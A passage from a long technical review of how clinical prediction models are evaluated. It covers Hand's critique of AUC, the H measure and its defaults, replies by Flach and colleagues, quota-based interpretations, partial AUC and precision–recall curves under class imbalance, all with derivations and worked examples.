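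Before Hand, Hilden (1991) called AUC an inconsistent criterion in *The Area under the ROC Curve and Its Competitors*, because tests whose effects on patients are indistinguishable can have different AUCs. Hilden proposed measures based on regret instead.

### From costs to cut-offs and back

Hand's derivation uses cut-offs on the model's score, which need not be a probability. Write F₀(t) and F₁(t) for the shares of patients without and with the condition who score below t. (Hand's 2009 paper labels diseased patients 0 and uses c for the harm of a missed case. Swapping both gives the usual medical convention, which Hand adopted a year later.) If doctors treat everyone who scores t or more, the expected loss is

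L(c, t) = c(1 − π)(1 − F₀(t)) + (1 − c)πF₁(t).

The loss is smallest, as explained earlier, at the score T where a share c of patients have the condition. On a smooth ROC curve that flattens steadily, there is exactly one such score for each c:

c = πf₁(T)/g(T), where g(T) = πf₁(T) + (1 − π)f₀(T).

The function g is the density of the scores among all patients.

Researchers testing a model often don't know c, but they can say which values are plausible and average the smallest achievable loss over them. Since each cost proportion has its own best cut-off, any set of weights on the cost proportions implies a set of weights on the cut-offs, and vice versa. Hand considered what happens if the weight on each cut-off is g, so that a cut-off counts in proportion to the number of patients with that score. The average loss is then

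∫ [c(T)(1 − π)(1 − F₀(T)) + (1 − c(T))πF₁(T)] g(T) dT.

From the equation for c, c(T)g(T) = πf₁(T) and (1 − c(T))g(T) = (1 − π)f₀(T). Substituting these gives

π(1 − π) ∫ [f₁(T)(1 − F₀(T)) + f₀(T)F₁(T)] dT.

Each of the two terms in the brackets integrates to the probability that a random patient without the condition outscores a random patient with it, which is 1 − AUC. Therefore

average minimum loss = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC).

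In a given population, ranking models by AUC is therefore the same as ranking them by this average loss. But g depends on each model's own scores, so the weighting can differ between models. Weighting by g means averaging the loss over patients, with the cost proportion for each patient set to the observed risk among patients with the same score. If one model puts most patients at about 5% risk, its AUC mostly reflects decisions in which a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false positive, whereas if another puts most of the same patients at about 30%, a missed case is mostly treated as only a little over twice as bad.

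### The rule-in and rule-out models again

This is easy to check with the two invented models from the previous section, which sort 1,000 patients into three risk groups. Each model gives only three risks, so the implied weights fall on only three cost proportions.

| Model | Cost proportion | Harm of a missed case, in false positives | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-in model | 75% | 0.33 | 16% |
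| | 20% | 4 | 20% |
| | 6% | 15 | 64% |
| Rule-out model | 40% | 1.5 | 20% |
| | 29% | 2.5 | 39% |
| | 2% | 50 | 41% |

The condition, the patients and the treatment are the same for both models. Yet the AUC of the rule-in model corresponds to a 16% chance that a false positive is three times as bad as a missed case, while the AUC of the rule-out model corresponds to a 0% chance.

One can also calculate each model's average loss with the other model's weights.

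| Weights taken from | Average loss, rule-in model | Average loss, rule-out model |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-in model | 0.0544 | 0.0461 |
| Rule-out model | 0.0461 | 0.0774 |

The rule-in and rule-out models each do better when both are judged with the other model's weights. Comparing their AUCs amounts to comparing 0.0544, which is 0.32 × (1 − 0.83), with 0.0774, which is 0.32 × (1 − 0.758). These numbers come from different rows, so they use different weights.

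(The two losses of 0.0461 are equal for a reason. In a calibrated model, a patient with risk p adds min(c, p) − cp to the loss at cost proportion c, and this expression stays the same when c and p change places.)

Hand gives a similar example with two ROC curves that both have an area of 0.75. The AUC's implied weight on equal harms (c = 0.5) is about 0.7 for one curve and zero for the other.

AUC can also be read as average sensitivity with every specificity equally likely, which uses the same distribution of specificities for all models. But except in special cases, two models that share a distribution of specificities can't also share a distribution of costs, so one has to choose which to hold fixed. Hand argues for costs, because the harm of an error depends on the medical problem, while users choose the specificity after seeing what a test can do.

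*Evaluating diagnostic tests*, Hand's 2010 version of the argument for medical readers, gives the example of two tests that both have a specificity of 90% at a sensitivity of 80%. Raising the first test's sensitivity to 85% would reduce its specificity to 10%, so staying at 80% is sensible. The second test can reach a sensitivity of 95% at a specificity of 89%, so hardly anyone would stay at 80%. A sensible user with fixed views about harm would therefore operate the two tests at different points.

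### The H measure

Hand's remedy is to choose one weight function w(c) and apply it to every model. Let M(c) be a model's loss at the best cut-off for c. Let M₀(c) be the smallest loss possible without a model, which is c(1 − π) from treating everyone when c is below the prevalence and (1 − c)π from treating no one when it is above. The H measure is

H = 1 − ∫ M(c)w(c) dc / ∫ M₀(c)w(c) dc.

The H measure is 0 for a useless model and 1 for a perfect one. Hand proposed the Beta(2,2) distribution, w(c) = 6c(1 − c), as the default weight. It is symmetric and peaks at c = 0.5. He rejected a uniform weight because it treats extreme and moderate cost ratios as equally likely. He admitted that his choice was arbitrary, and wanted researchers with some knowledge of the harms to also use a weight of their own. For example, a Beta(2,4) distribution peaks at c = 0.25, where a missed case is three times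 as bad as a false positive.

H and AUC can disagree because part of a ROC curve sags below the straight line between two of its own points. Hand compares three invented curves, one with an AUC of 0.5 and two with an AUC of 0.75. The curve with the lower AUC has such a sag, but its H of 0.348 is higher than the others' 0.293 and 0.288. A cut-off in the sag is never the best one for any cost proportion, so the sag doesn't affect H. Bridging it with a straight line raises the area to 0.75, the same as the other two curves, but their H values are still lower, so the sag explains only part of the disagreement.

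The medical example in Hand's 2010 paper is a screening questionnaire for osteoporosis. The data came from 846 women aged 48 to 81, 65 of whom had the disease according to spinal X-rays. Hand fitted a logistic regression to each of the 511 possible combinations of nine variables, including age, height, past use of hormone replacement therapy and daily cups of tea or coffee. Across these models, the correlation between AUC and H was only 0.58, and the two measures ranked different models first.

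| Model | AUC | H | Cost proportion at the peak of the AUC's score weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest AUC (eight variables) | 0.694 | 0.062 | 0.018 |
| Highest H (five variables) | 0.645 | 0.084 | 0.034 |

The ROC curve of the eight-variable model lies above the other except near the bottom left corner, where the curves cross and the questionnaire would flag very few women. With a prevalence of 7.7%, this corner contains the best cut-offs for someone who considers the two errors about equally bad, and the default H gives the most weight to roughly equal costs.

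The example supports Hand's complaint about consistency, since the cost proportions of 0.018 and 0.034 correspond to missed cases being 55 and 28 times as bad as false positives. But it makes a poor case for the default H. A questionnaire that leads only to a further test should probably count missed cases much more heavily than false positives, and Hand concedes that skewing the weight this way is "not unreasonable". The five-variable model scores better on H largely because of how it performs for users who would flag almost no one.

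### A default that depends on prevalence

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, report hearing from users who had the same difficulty, with a rarer class that made up 2.4% of the data in one case and 0.032% in another. When a condition is that rare and the two errors count equally, treating no one produces a tiny loss, so a symmetric weight makes little sense. Hand and Anagnostopoulos moved the weight's peak to c = π with a Beta(1 + π, 2 − π) distribution. In the osteoporosis data, this distribution would peak where a missed case is 12 times as bad as a false positive.

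They first considered a Beta(2, 1/π) distribution, which has the same peak, but rejected it because swapping the labels "diseased" and "healthy" would not produce its mirror image. When half the patients have the condition, the rejected version becomes Beta(2, 2) and the adopted version becomes the flatter Beta(1.5, 1.5). The paper's conclusion mistakenly says that the adopted version becomes Beta(2, 2).

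An expert can also replace π with a best guess at c and make the hump narrower to express more confidence. Without such a guess, the new default assumes that rarer conditions are worse to miss. That may often be true, but some rare conditions, such as a trivial skin complaint, do little harm when missed. The revised weight also changes when the same model is used in a population with a different prevalence, even if a missed case does the same harm there.

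Flores and colleagues object that Beta weights are hard to interpret. On the log-odds scale, a uniform weight on c is concentrated around equal harms, although it looks neutral, and Beta(2,2) is even more concentrated. They also doubt that clinical experts can say how spread out such a distribution should be, and would rather ask them for the lowest and highest plausible thresholds.

H also cannot detect miscalibration. For each c, the calculation uses the best cut-off in the test data, whatever risk the model assigns to it, so dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave H unchanged. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) shows that H equals the expected value of a scaled, weighted Brier score when the risks are well calibrated.

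### The reply: cut-offs chosen without regard to cost

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) gave the best-known defence of AUC against Hand in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. They accept his algebra but call it overly optimistic to assume, as he does, that users always find the best cut-off. Users may know nothing about ROC curves, and the best cut-off in one set of patients may not be the best in the next.

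A different thought experiment uses a randomly chosen patient's score as the cut-off, whatever the costs are, and separately draws the cost proportion from a uniform distribution. Neither step requires a distribution of costs that depends on the model.

To derive the result, they double the loss, so that it equals the share of patients the cut-off misclassifies when the two errors count equally. Under a uniform distribution, c and 1 − c both average one half, so the doubled loss at any cut-off still averages to the share of patients misclassified.

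The second step is to find the chance of misclassifying a random patient when another random patient supplies the cut-off. The two have the same disease status with probability π² + (1 − π)², and the chance of an error is then one half. They have different statuses with probability 2π(1 − π), and then an error occurs if the model ranks them the wrong way round, which has probability 1 − AUC. So

expected loss = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC) + [π² + (1 − π)²]/2.

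The second term is the same for every model in a given population, so the model with the higher AUC has the lower expected loss. (On this doubled scale, Hand's average minimum loss would be 4π(1 − π)(1 − AUC).)

Flach and colleagues also question how new H is. They show that it is a variant of the area under the cost curve, an older summary by Chris Drummond and Robert Holte that averages the minimum loss over "skew", a quantity combining costs with prevalence. H replaces skew with the cost proportion and the uniform weight with a Beta(2,2) weight. Flach and colleagues consider neither change better justified than the original. They have a point about the weight, since Hand himself called his choice arbitrary.

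### What the random cut-off implies

The formula is correct, but it assumes that a clinic would choose its cut-off in a strange way, by using the score of a randomly chosen patient. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a condition, and a model ranks all 200 above all the others, so its AUC is 1. If the cut-off comes from one of the 800 patients without the condition, doctors will needlessly treat 400 people on average. If it comes from one of the 200 with the condition, they will miss 100 cases on average. The expected number of errors is 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 100 = 340, an expected loss of 0.34. Treating no one would produce 200 errors, a loss of 0.20. The expected losses of the rule-in and rule-out models are 0.39 and 0.42.

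Using a perfect ranking this way is thus worse than having no model. A perfect ranker beats both treating everyone and treating no one only if the prevalence is between about 29% and 71%. Flach and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that when the two classes count equally, even a perfect ranker has an expected loss of one quarter because of its poor cut-offs.

The comparison is less lopsided if missed cases count for more. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, extended the formula to any distribution of costs, after a suggestion from Hand. Writing c̄ for the average cost proportion, the expected loss is

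π(1 − π)(1 − 2AUC) + π(1 − c̄) + (1 − π)c̄.

At 20% prevalence and an average cost proportion of 10%, a perfect ranker has a loss of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for treating everyone. The rule-in model has a loss of 0.154, only slightly lower than treating everyone, and the rule-out model has a higher loss of 0.177.

In this general formula, the costs appear only in terms that are the same for all models, so they don't affect which model is better. A surgeon who thinks a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless operation gets the same ranking of models as one who thinks the two are equally bad. That is reasonable if the cut-off has nothing to do with the costs, but it means the reply leaves out the issue that critics of AUC raised. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues themselves say that users will hardly ever have so little information when they apply a model, and they offer the case as instructive.

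Their paper also includes a policy under which doctors do respond to costs. They treat a share 1 − c of patients, starting with the highest scores, so they treat more people when missed cases matter more. With uniform costs, the expected loss is again a straight-line function of AUC:

π(1 − π)(1 − 2AUC) + 1/3.

Under this policy, a model that ranks patients perfectly has an average loss of 0.173 at 20% prevalence. Doctors with no model would have a lower average loss, 0.16, if they treated everyone when c was below 20% and no one otherwise. The policy does badly because it ignores prevalence. A urologist with a threshold of 10% would have to biopsy 90% of men, no matter how few had cancer or how clearly the model identified them.

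### The charge restated without costs

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, responded by dropping costs from the argument altogether. (They also credit Hilden's closely related work, which others had recently brought to their attention.) They first convert each model's scores into calibrated risks, so that a share s of the patients who score s have the condition. A cut-off is then a risk with the same meaning for every model. Next they take the share of patients whom the model classifies correctly and average it over cut-offs, again with each cut-off weighted by the number of patients who have that score. The result is

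π²/2 + (1 − π)²/2 + 2π(1 − π)AUC.

This is exactly 1 minus the expected loss of Flach and colleagues, so the two sides agree on the arithmetic. They disagree about whether the average is the same for all models. In the reply it is the same, because every patient is equally likely to supply the threshold. Hand and Anagnostopoulos say it differs, because patients' predicted risks depend on the model. When patients are drawn at random, the rule-in model gives a threshold of 75% in 16% of draws, while the rule-out model never gives one above 40%. Hand and Anagnostopoulos argue that it would be irrational to expect a 90% threshold if the clinic used logistic regression but not to expect one if it used another method.

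*One Curve, Different Weights*, a paper on lending decisions, puts the disagreement in a compact form. If a policy approves the top k of n applicants, and Jₖ is the Youden index of that policy, *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) gives

AUC = 1/2 + (J₁ + … + Jₙ₋₁)/n.

Approving three applicants out of ten therefore has the same weight, 1/10, for every model. But the error costs that make three the best number for a lender to approve may be quite different from one model to another.

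Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept that some users fix the number of people they select. If a screening clinic can examine only a given share of people, its risk cut-off will rightly vary from model to model, and AUC is then coherent. They still think AUC is inappropriate, because it treats examining hardly anyone and examining almost everyone as equally likely plans. They conclude that AUC is either incoherent or inappropriate, depending on how users choose the cut-off.

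### What survives on each side

Hand's result holds wherever doctors choose thresholds by weighing harms, as the surgeons using ADNEX and the urologist considering biopsies do. In that setting, a difference between two AUCs isn't a difference in average harm under any single weighting of the harms applied to both models. The reply offers a different interpretation of AUC, in which the threshold is unrelated to the harms, so it doesn't justify reading the difference as one in average harm.

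The reply does show that calling AUC "fundamentally incoherent" without qualification is too strong. The probability of ranking a random pair correctly means the same thing for every model, and Flach and colleagues point out that Hand's criticism does not apply to this probability. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues complain that many people in machine learning misread Hand as having shown that AUC is flawed for every purpose. Anagnostopoulos, Hand and Adams (2024) later wrote in *Measuring classification performance*, their software manual, that AUC is coherent for anyone who considers the relative severity of errors irrelevant to performance.

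Hand's H measure can rank two models differently from AUC only if their ROC curves cross, which was already a known reason to distrust AUC. But crossings are common. Hand cites a comparison of classifiers on ten data sets in which one method dominated the rest on only one data set. Developers also often compare small variations on a single model, whose similar curves are likely to cross somewhere.

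The choice of weight in H doesn't always change the ranking of models either. In the manual's diabetes example, with 221 test patients, linear discriminant analysis has an H of 0.48 and a nearest-neighbour method has 0.37 when the weight peaks at the prevalence. When the weight peaks at equal harms, the values are 0.44 and 0.35.

The choice of weight determines whether H is higher for the rule-in or the rule-out model. With the Beta(2,2) weight, H is 0.39 for the rule-in model and 0.12 for the rule-out model. The prevalence-based default ranks them in the same order, as does AUC. But doctors with thresholds between 5% and 10% do better with the rule-out model, and that range receives only about 2% of the Beta(2,2) weight and 7% of the prevalence-based default. If researchers followed Hand's first recommendation and used what they knew about the harms, they could confine the weight to thresholds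 between 5% and 10%. H would then be higher for the rule-out model, however they spread the weight within that range.

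## The defence of AUC as a measure of ranking

Most researchers who report an AUC want to know whether a model predicts higher risks for patients with the condition than for patients without it, and do not think of the AUC as an average of losses. Defenders of AUC say that it measures how well a model ranks patients, and that critics fault it for failing to measure something else.

### Discrimination as a separate question

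Van Calster and colleagues see "no grounds" for calling AUC misleading, because a measure of discrimination isn't meant to reflect the harms of errors. They list AUC among the measures that every study should report. They don't oppose decision analysis, and one of them, Andrew Vickers, introduced decision curves.

A model has to discriminate to be useful at all. Suppose a model's ROC curve is the diagonal, so that any cut-off flags the same share s of patients with the condition and of patients without it. Its net benefit is then

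s × [π − (1 − π) × c/(1 − c)],

which is s times the net benefit of treating everyone. If treating everyone has a positive net benefit, doctors should do that and ignore the model. If it has a negative one, they should treat no one. No cut-off can rescue such a model.

Ranking is also harder to repair than calibration. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, compare two models on test data in which the two classes are equally common. One is a naive Bayes classifier, a simple method whose scores are often too extreme, and the other is a decision tree. The table gives each model's loss, averaged over all cost proportions, under three ways of choosing the cut-off. (The scale is the doubled one from the previous section, on which the best strategy without a model has an average loss of 0.25.)

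| Cut-off | Naive Bayes (AUC 0.79) | Decision tree (AUC 0.67) |
|---|---|---|
| Always a score of 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| A score equal to the cost proportion | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Whatever score flags a share of cases set by the cost proportion | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The naive Bayes scores are worse than useless when taken as probabilities, but they give the lowest loss in the table when used only as a ranking. The tree has the better Brier score, and only the AUC shows that the naive Bayes model contains more information.

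Critics can accept all of this, because a doctor who uses a published model such as Framingham gets its risk estimates uncorrected. Good discrimination is also necessary but not sufficient for a model to aid decisions, and Van Calster and colleagues themselves say that researchers shouldn't cite it as proof, even together with good calibration. On this point the two sides mostly disagree about what readers will infer from an AUC. The habit of grading models as "good" above some AUC suggests that the critics have reason to worry.

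### No subjective input, and no direct dependence on prevalence

Hand lists objectivity among the merits of AUC. Two researchers with the same data will get the same AUC, but they could get different values of net benefit or the H measure if they chose different thresholds or weights. As the previous section explained, Hand's answer is that AUC still implies a weighting of harms, but one the researchers did not choose.

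The AUC's independence from prevalence has a clearer practical use. In a case-control study, researchers might recruit 300 patients with a rare cancer and 300 without it, which creates an artificial prevalence of 50%. Sensitivity is calculated only from the first group and specificity only from the second, so the researchers can calculate the AUC without knowing how common the cancer is. They would need the true prevalence from another source to calculate a meaningful net benefit or Brier score. Even Halligan and colleagues accept that a measure that doesn't require the prevalence is useful early in development.

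But AUC stays the same only if the scores keep the same distribution within each group. A hospital with a higher prevalence usually also has a different mix of patients, so the AUC can change even if the model is just as accurate. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) simulates this with a single-predictor model.

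| New population | Spread of the predictor | True effect of the predictor | AUC | AUC if the model were correct there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the original | 1 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| More uniform patients | 0.75 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| More varied patients, weaker effect | 1.5 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

In the second row the model is still correct, and the AUC falls only because more uniform patients are harder to tell apart. In the third row the model is wrong because it exaggerates the effect of the predictor by half, but the greater variety of patients compensates exactly (1.5 × 2 = 3), so the AUC doesn't change. The last column shows the remedy that Nieboer and colleagues favour, which is to simulate outcomes for the new patients from the model's own predicted risks, calculate the resulting AUC, and compare it with the observed AUC.

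They applied this to a model that predicts death within six months of a traumatic brain injury from age, pupil reactions and a movement score. Its AUC was 0.71 in the trial used to develop it and ranged from 0.64 to 0.85 in 14 other studies. In one study the AUC fell to 0.68 mainly because the patients were more alike. In at least eight others, errors in the model's coefficients substantially affected the AUC. Someone who saw only the 14 AUCs could not have told these cases apart.

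### When one ROC curve lies above another

If one model's ROC curve is nowhere below another's, it dominates the other curve and its AUC is at least as large. Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept this case as an intuitive motivation for AUC in the paper that revised the H measure.

Take any cut-off on the lower curve, with false positive rate x and sensitivity y. The higher curve has a point with the same false positive rate and a sensitivity of at least y. The expected loss at a point (x, y) is

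c(1 − π)x + (1 − c)π(1 − y),

which never rises as y rises. So whatever cut-off the doctors choose for the lower model, the higher model offers one that is at least as good, for every cost proportion and every prevalence. If the matching point falls on a straight line between two actual cut-offs, the loss changes steadily along that line, and one of its ends is at least as good as the point itself. The same holds for net benefit.

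The dominating curve also has the larger area, so here AUC picks the right model without any information about costs.

The proof assumes that doctors use the best cut-off for each model. If they instead apply the threshold c directly to the predictions, a dominating model with badly calibrated risks can still do worse. An AUC also does not show whether a curve dominates. AUCs of 0.83 and 0.76 are compatible with domination, but the rule-in and rule-out models have these same AUCs and their curves cross. If two curves still cross after straight lines have replaced any sags, each model is better at some cost proportion.

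ROC curves often cross in practice, though perhaps less often than Hand's figure suggests. By that figure, a single method dominated all the others in only one data set in ten, but when just two methods are compared, one may well dominate the other more often. Curves drawn from small samples can also cross by chance when the true curves don't. It would still be unwise to assume domination without plotting the curves.

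### Which measure best detects the better model?

Even when one model is better throughout, a limited sample can make the worse one look better. *An Empirical Evaluation of Ranking Measures With Respect to Robustness to Noise* (Berrar, 2014) tested how often this happens with AUC and competing measures.

Berrar first experimented with simulated data, giving 100 cases random scores between 0 and 1 and labelling those with scores of at least 0.5 as positive. Berrar replaced 10 of these scores at random to create the better model, and a further 10 to create the worse one. Berrar then added noise, repeated the exercise 10,000 times at each noise level, and counted how often each measure preferred the worse model. The H measure did slightly better than AUC when the noise was in the labels, but AUC did better when it was in the scores. When Berrar deleted positive cases to make the classes unequal,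 the two measures performed about the same.

The second set of experiments used ten public data sets and compared a naive Bayes model with a worse version of it, in which random numbers replaced 10% of the scores. Averaging Berrar's results over the ten data sets gives the following rates of choosing the wrong model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between sensitivity and the false positive rate at any cut-off.

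| Where Berrar added 10% noise | AUC | H measure | Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels, all data | 4.3% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Class labels, training data only | 2.4% | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| Predictors, all data | 2.9% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| Predictors, training data only | 2.4% | 3.6% | 3.4% |

AUC was the most reliable of the three on average, but the differences were small and not consistent. With noise in the training labels, H was wrong 10.9% of the time on one data set, compared with 3.3% for AUC, but on another H was wrong 0.2% of the time and AUC 1.4%. Berrar's new measure, proposed in the same paper, did slightly better than AUC. A variant of AUC that also rewards large gaps between scores did very badly on two data sets, rating the worse model higher in 65% to 78% of the runs.

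These results are a fair reason to prefer AUC when data are scarce. They don't address the critics' main point, because Berrar made the worse model by replacing a random tenth of the scores. This pulls every point of the ROC curve towards the diagonal, so the better model has the higher curve throughout, except by chance or where the original curve sags. Every sensible measure would then choose the same model given enough data. The experiments contain no case in which one model is better for a surgeon with a low threshold and the other for a surgeon with a high one. Berrar also warns readers not to dismiss the arguments of Hilden and Hand lightly.

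### Filling a fixed number of places

In the decisions discussed so far, a doctor could consider each patient separately. But in an intensive care unit with 20 beds, giving a bed to one patient may mean refusing another, so the unit needs a list with the right patients at the top.

The harms of the two errors drop out of the comparison between models. If exactly a share s of patients get a place, the false positives are s − TP and the false negatives are π − TP, so the expected loss is

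c(s − TP) + (1 − c)(π − TP) = cs + (1 − c)π − TP.

Only the last term depends on the model, so the model that finds more true cases among the s selected is better, whether a missed case is twice or fifty times as bad as a wasted place. Flores and colleagues likewise show that, with a fixed quota, ranking models by net benefit gives the same order as ranking them by the share of selected patients who have the condition.

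This reverses the comparison between the rule-in and rule-out models. When doctors could treat everyone with a risk above a threshold of 5% to 10%, the rule-out model was better despite its lower AUC. But suppose a clinic has only 300 places for the 1,000 patients, and picks at random within a risk group when places run short. It would treat 148 of the 200 cases if it used the rule-in model, and about 109 if it used the rule-out model. The clinic would reach more cases with the rule-in model at any capacity below about 510 places, a range that presumably covers most clinics that are short of places.

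If nobody knows the capacity when testing the model, AUC gives an average over the possibilities. Suppose every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Choosing a share this way amounts to drawing a patient at random and selecting everyone who scores higher. With probability π the drawn patient has the condition, and on average half of the patients with the condition score higher. With probability 1 − π the drawn patient does not have it, and the expected share of patients with the condition who score higher is the AUC. So

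average sensitivity = π/2 + (1 − π)AUC.

With a prevalence of 10% and an AUC of 0.8, the average is 0.05 + 0.72 = 0.77. Selecting patients at random would give 0.50, and a perfect ranking would give 0.95.

Flores and colleagues accordingly match AUC to decisions with a quota of uncertain size, such as allocating intensive care beds. Hand and Anagnostopoulos also accept that AUC is coherent under a quota, but they call the assumption that the quota is equally likely to be any share of patients "seldom if ever appropriate". An intensive care unit might have beds for 3% to 8% of the patients it assesses, but never for 90%. If 10% of patients have the condition and there are beds for 5%, even a perfect model can find at most half of those with the condition, so an average sensitivity of 0.77 does not describe the results the unit will see. If the unit knows its capacity, it can count the cases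 each model would find at that capacity.

A limit on places is also usually a maximum rather than a quota. With 600 places and a threshold of 10%, doctors using the rule-in model would treat the 360 patients in its high and middle groups and leave 240 places empty, because everyone else has a risk of only 6%. The limit then has no effect on who is treated, so the harms matter again and the rule-out model is again the better choice. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models in the presence of resource constraints*, Singh, Shah and Vickers, who support net benefit, give a method for calculating it when resources are limited.

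### Rare conditions and the precision–recall curve

In machine learning, the most common complaint about AUC is that it is misleading when one class is much rarer than the other (class imbalance). Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a condition, and a model correctly flags 80 of them but also flags 20 patients without it. Adding 99 false positives would raise the false positive rate by only one percentage point, which is barely visible on a ROC curve. But the share of flagged patients who have the condition would fall from 80% to about 40%.

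That share is called precision, or positive predictive value. The precision–recall curve plots it against sensitivity, which machine learning researchers call recall. Many of them recommend the area under this curve instead of AUC for rare outcomes. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) supports the recommendation with simulations and a reanalysis of published work. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which presents a new classification method, cites it for the claim that AUC can mislead under severe imbalance.

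Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, trace the idea to an aside in a paper by Davis and Goadrich, who gave an intuition like the one above but did not test it. Richardson and colleagues simulated three models of differing skill on 10,000 cases, with 1, 9 or 99 negative cases for every positive one, and repeated this 1,000 times. Each model's typical AUC was the same at all three ratios, but the precision–recall area changed drastically even though the models' skill had not. At one point on a model's ROC curve, precision was 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99.

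The precision–recall area is hard to interpret without knowing the prevalence. A model that ranks at random scores 0.5 on AUC, but its precision–recall area equals the prevalence. An area of 0.30 is therefore far better than chance at a prevalence of 1% but worse than chance at 50%. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the chance level, dividing by it and rescaling, but none of these removed the dependence on prevalence. *Resolving power* (2023) adds that estimates of the curve are imprecise in small or very unbalanced samples, which is a drawback because people recommend the measure for rare outcomes.

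McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, went further and asked which errors each area rewards a model for correcting. Averaging over the scores of patients with the condition as cut-offs, they show that

AUC = 1 − average of FPR,

precision–recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR / share flagged),

where FPR is the false positive rate at each cut-off. Dividing by the share flagged gives extra weight to cut-offs that flag few patients, so the second measure mostly reflects the top of the ranking.

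A ranking of ten patients illustrates the effect. If the two with the condition are in second and fifth place, the AUC is 0.75 and the precision–recall area, calculated as the average precision at the two cases, is 0.45. Moving either the first case up to first place or the second case up to fourth raises the AUC to 0.81. The precision–recall area rises to 0.70 with the first change but only to 0.50 with the second. Yet a clinic that treats the top four patients gains nothing from the first change, while the second lets it treat a patient it would have missed.

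McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUC and the precision–recall area should depend on how the model will be used, not on how rare the condition is. They recommend the precision–recall area where false positives are expensive, such as when picking a few molecules for costly laboratory tests, and AUC for cancer screening, where missed cases are worse than false positives. Their own reasoning only partly supports the second recommendation, because it implies that a screening measure should give extra weight to errors low in the ranking, and AUC weights all errors equally.

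They also found that choosing models by the precision–recall area can be unfair when a condition is much more common in one group of patients than in another. High scores then come mostly from the group with the higher prevalence, so the choice favours improvements there. They simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly chose the best of 15 random changes to the ranking. Choosing by AUC improved the ranking in both groups, but choosing by the precision–recall area improved it in the higher-prevalence group and made it worse in the other. The evidence from four real data sets was weaker, with mixed results where the groups had similar prevalences, but the bias grew with the difference in prevalence.

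McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that recommend the precision–recall area for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 gave no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make that claim.

Van Calster and colleagues object on more clinical grounds that precision and recall both leave out the true negatives. With a model like ADNEX, these are the patients who can avoid an unnecessary operation, and helping them do so is much of the model's purpose.

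These replies establish that a rare outcome does not inflate AUC, but a model with a high AUC may still produce mostly false alarms, which is the worry behind the complaint. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) reports the precision–recall area alongside AUC for this reason. But the precision–recall area also averages over cut-offs, so it doesn't give the number of false alarms at the cut-off a clinic will use. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software that looks for early cancer in patients with Barrett's oesophagus, makes this point about both measures. Finding that number requires choosing a cut-off and counting the false alarms at a realistic prevalence.

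### Partial AUC

Researchers who care only about the top of the ranking can instead calculate the area under part of the ROC curve, such as the part where the false positive rate is below 10%. Richardson and colleagues recommend this partial AUC in response to an example from Saito and Rehmsmeier, in which two models have similar AUCs but one is much better among the highest scores. The partial AUC separates the two models and, unlike the area under the precision–recall curve, does not change with prevalence.

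To a decision analyst, that last property is a defect. Suppose the slope of a ROC curve is 1 where the false positive rate is 10%. By the slope rule, this point is best for a doctor whose threshold equals the prevalence. If half the patients have the condition, limiting the false positive rate to 10% therefore restricts the comparison to thresholds of 50% and above, which assume that a missed case is at most as bad as a false positive. If 1% have it, the same limit allows every threshold from 1% upwards, including those of doctors who think a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false positive.

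Van Calster and colleagues make the same objection to minimum sensitivities. A rule such as "we must find at least 90% of cancers" can require very different risk thresholds, depending on the prevalence and the specificity. They calculate a partial area for ADNEX anyway, ignoring sensitivities below 80%, and get 0.14 out of a possible 0.20, which means that the average specificity over the remaining range is about 70%. That average is much harder to explain to a surgeon than the probability of ranking a woman with cancer above a woman without it.

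Flores and colleagues say that attempts to use only part of the area have not produced a clear interpretation in terms of decisions. They derive one for the concordant partial AUC, a recent version, and find that it averages over thresholds that depend on the model's own scores. Hand objects to the full AUC for the same reason. Hand and Anagnostopoulos, however, allow that a partial AUC may be coherent or incoherent, depending on how one chooses the range and the cut-off within it.

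The partial area under the curve comes closest to making sense when the condition is rare and the clinic has a limited number of places. If 1% of patients have the condition, a model that flags 10% of those without it will flag between 9.9% and 10.9% of all patients, so limiting the false positive rate is nearly the same as limiting the number of places. Even then, the partial area averages over every capacity from zero up to the limit, including many that the clinic would never choose.

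## The case that the Brier score picks the wrong test

The Brier score is an obvious alternative to AUC because it reflects calibration as well as discrimination. *Weighted Brier Score* calls the ordinary score particularly useful when one of two models discriminates better and the other is better calibrated, as with Framingham and QRISK2.

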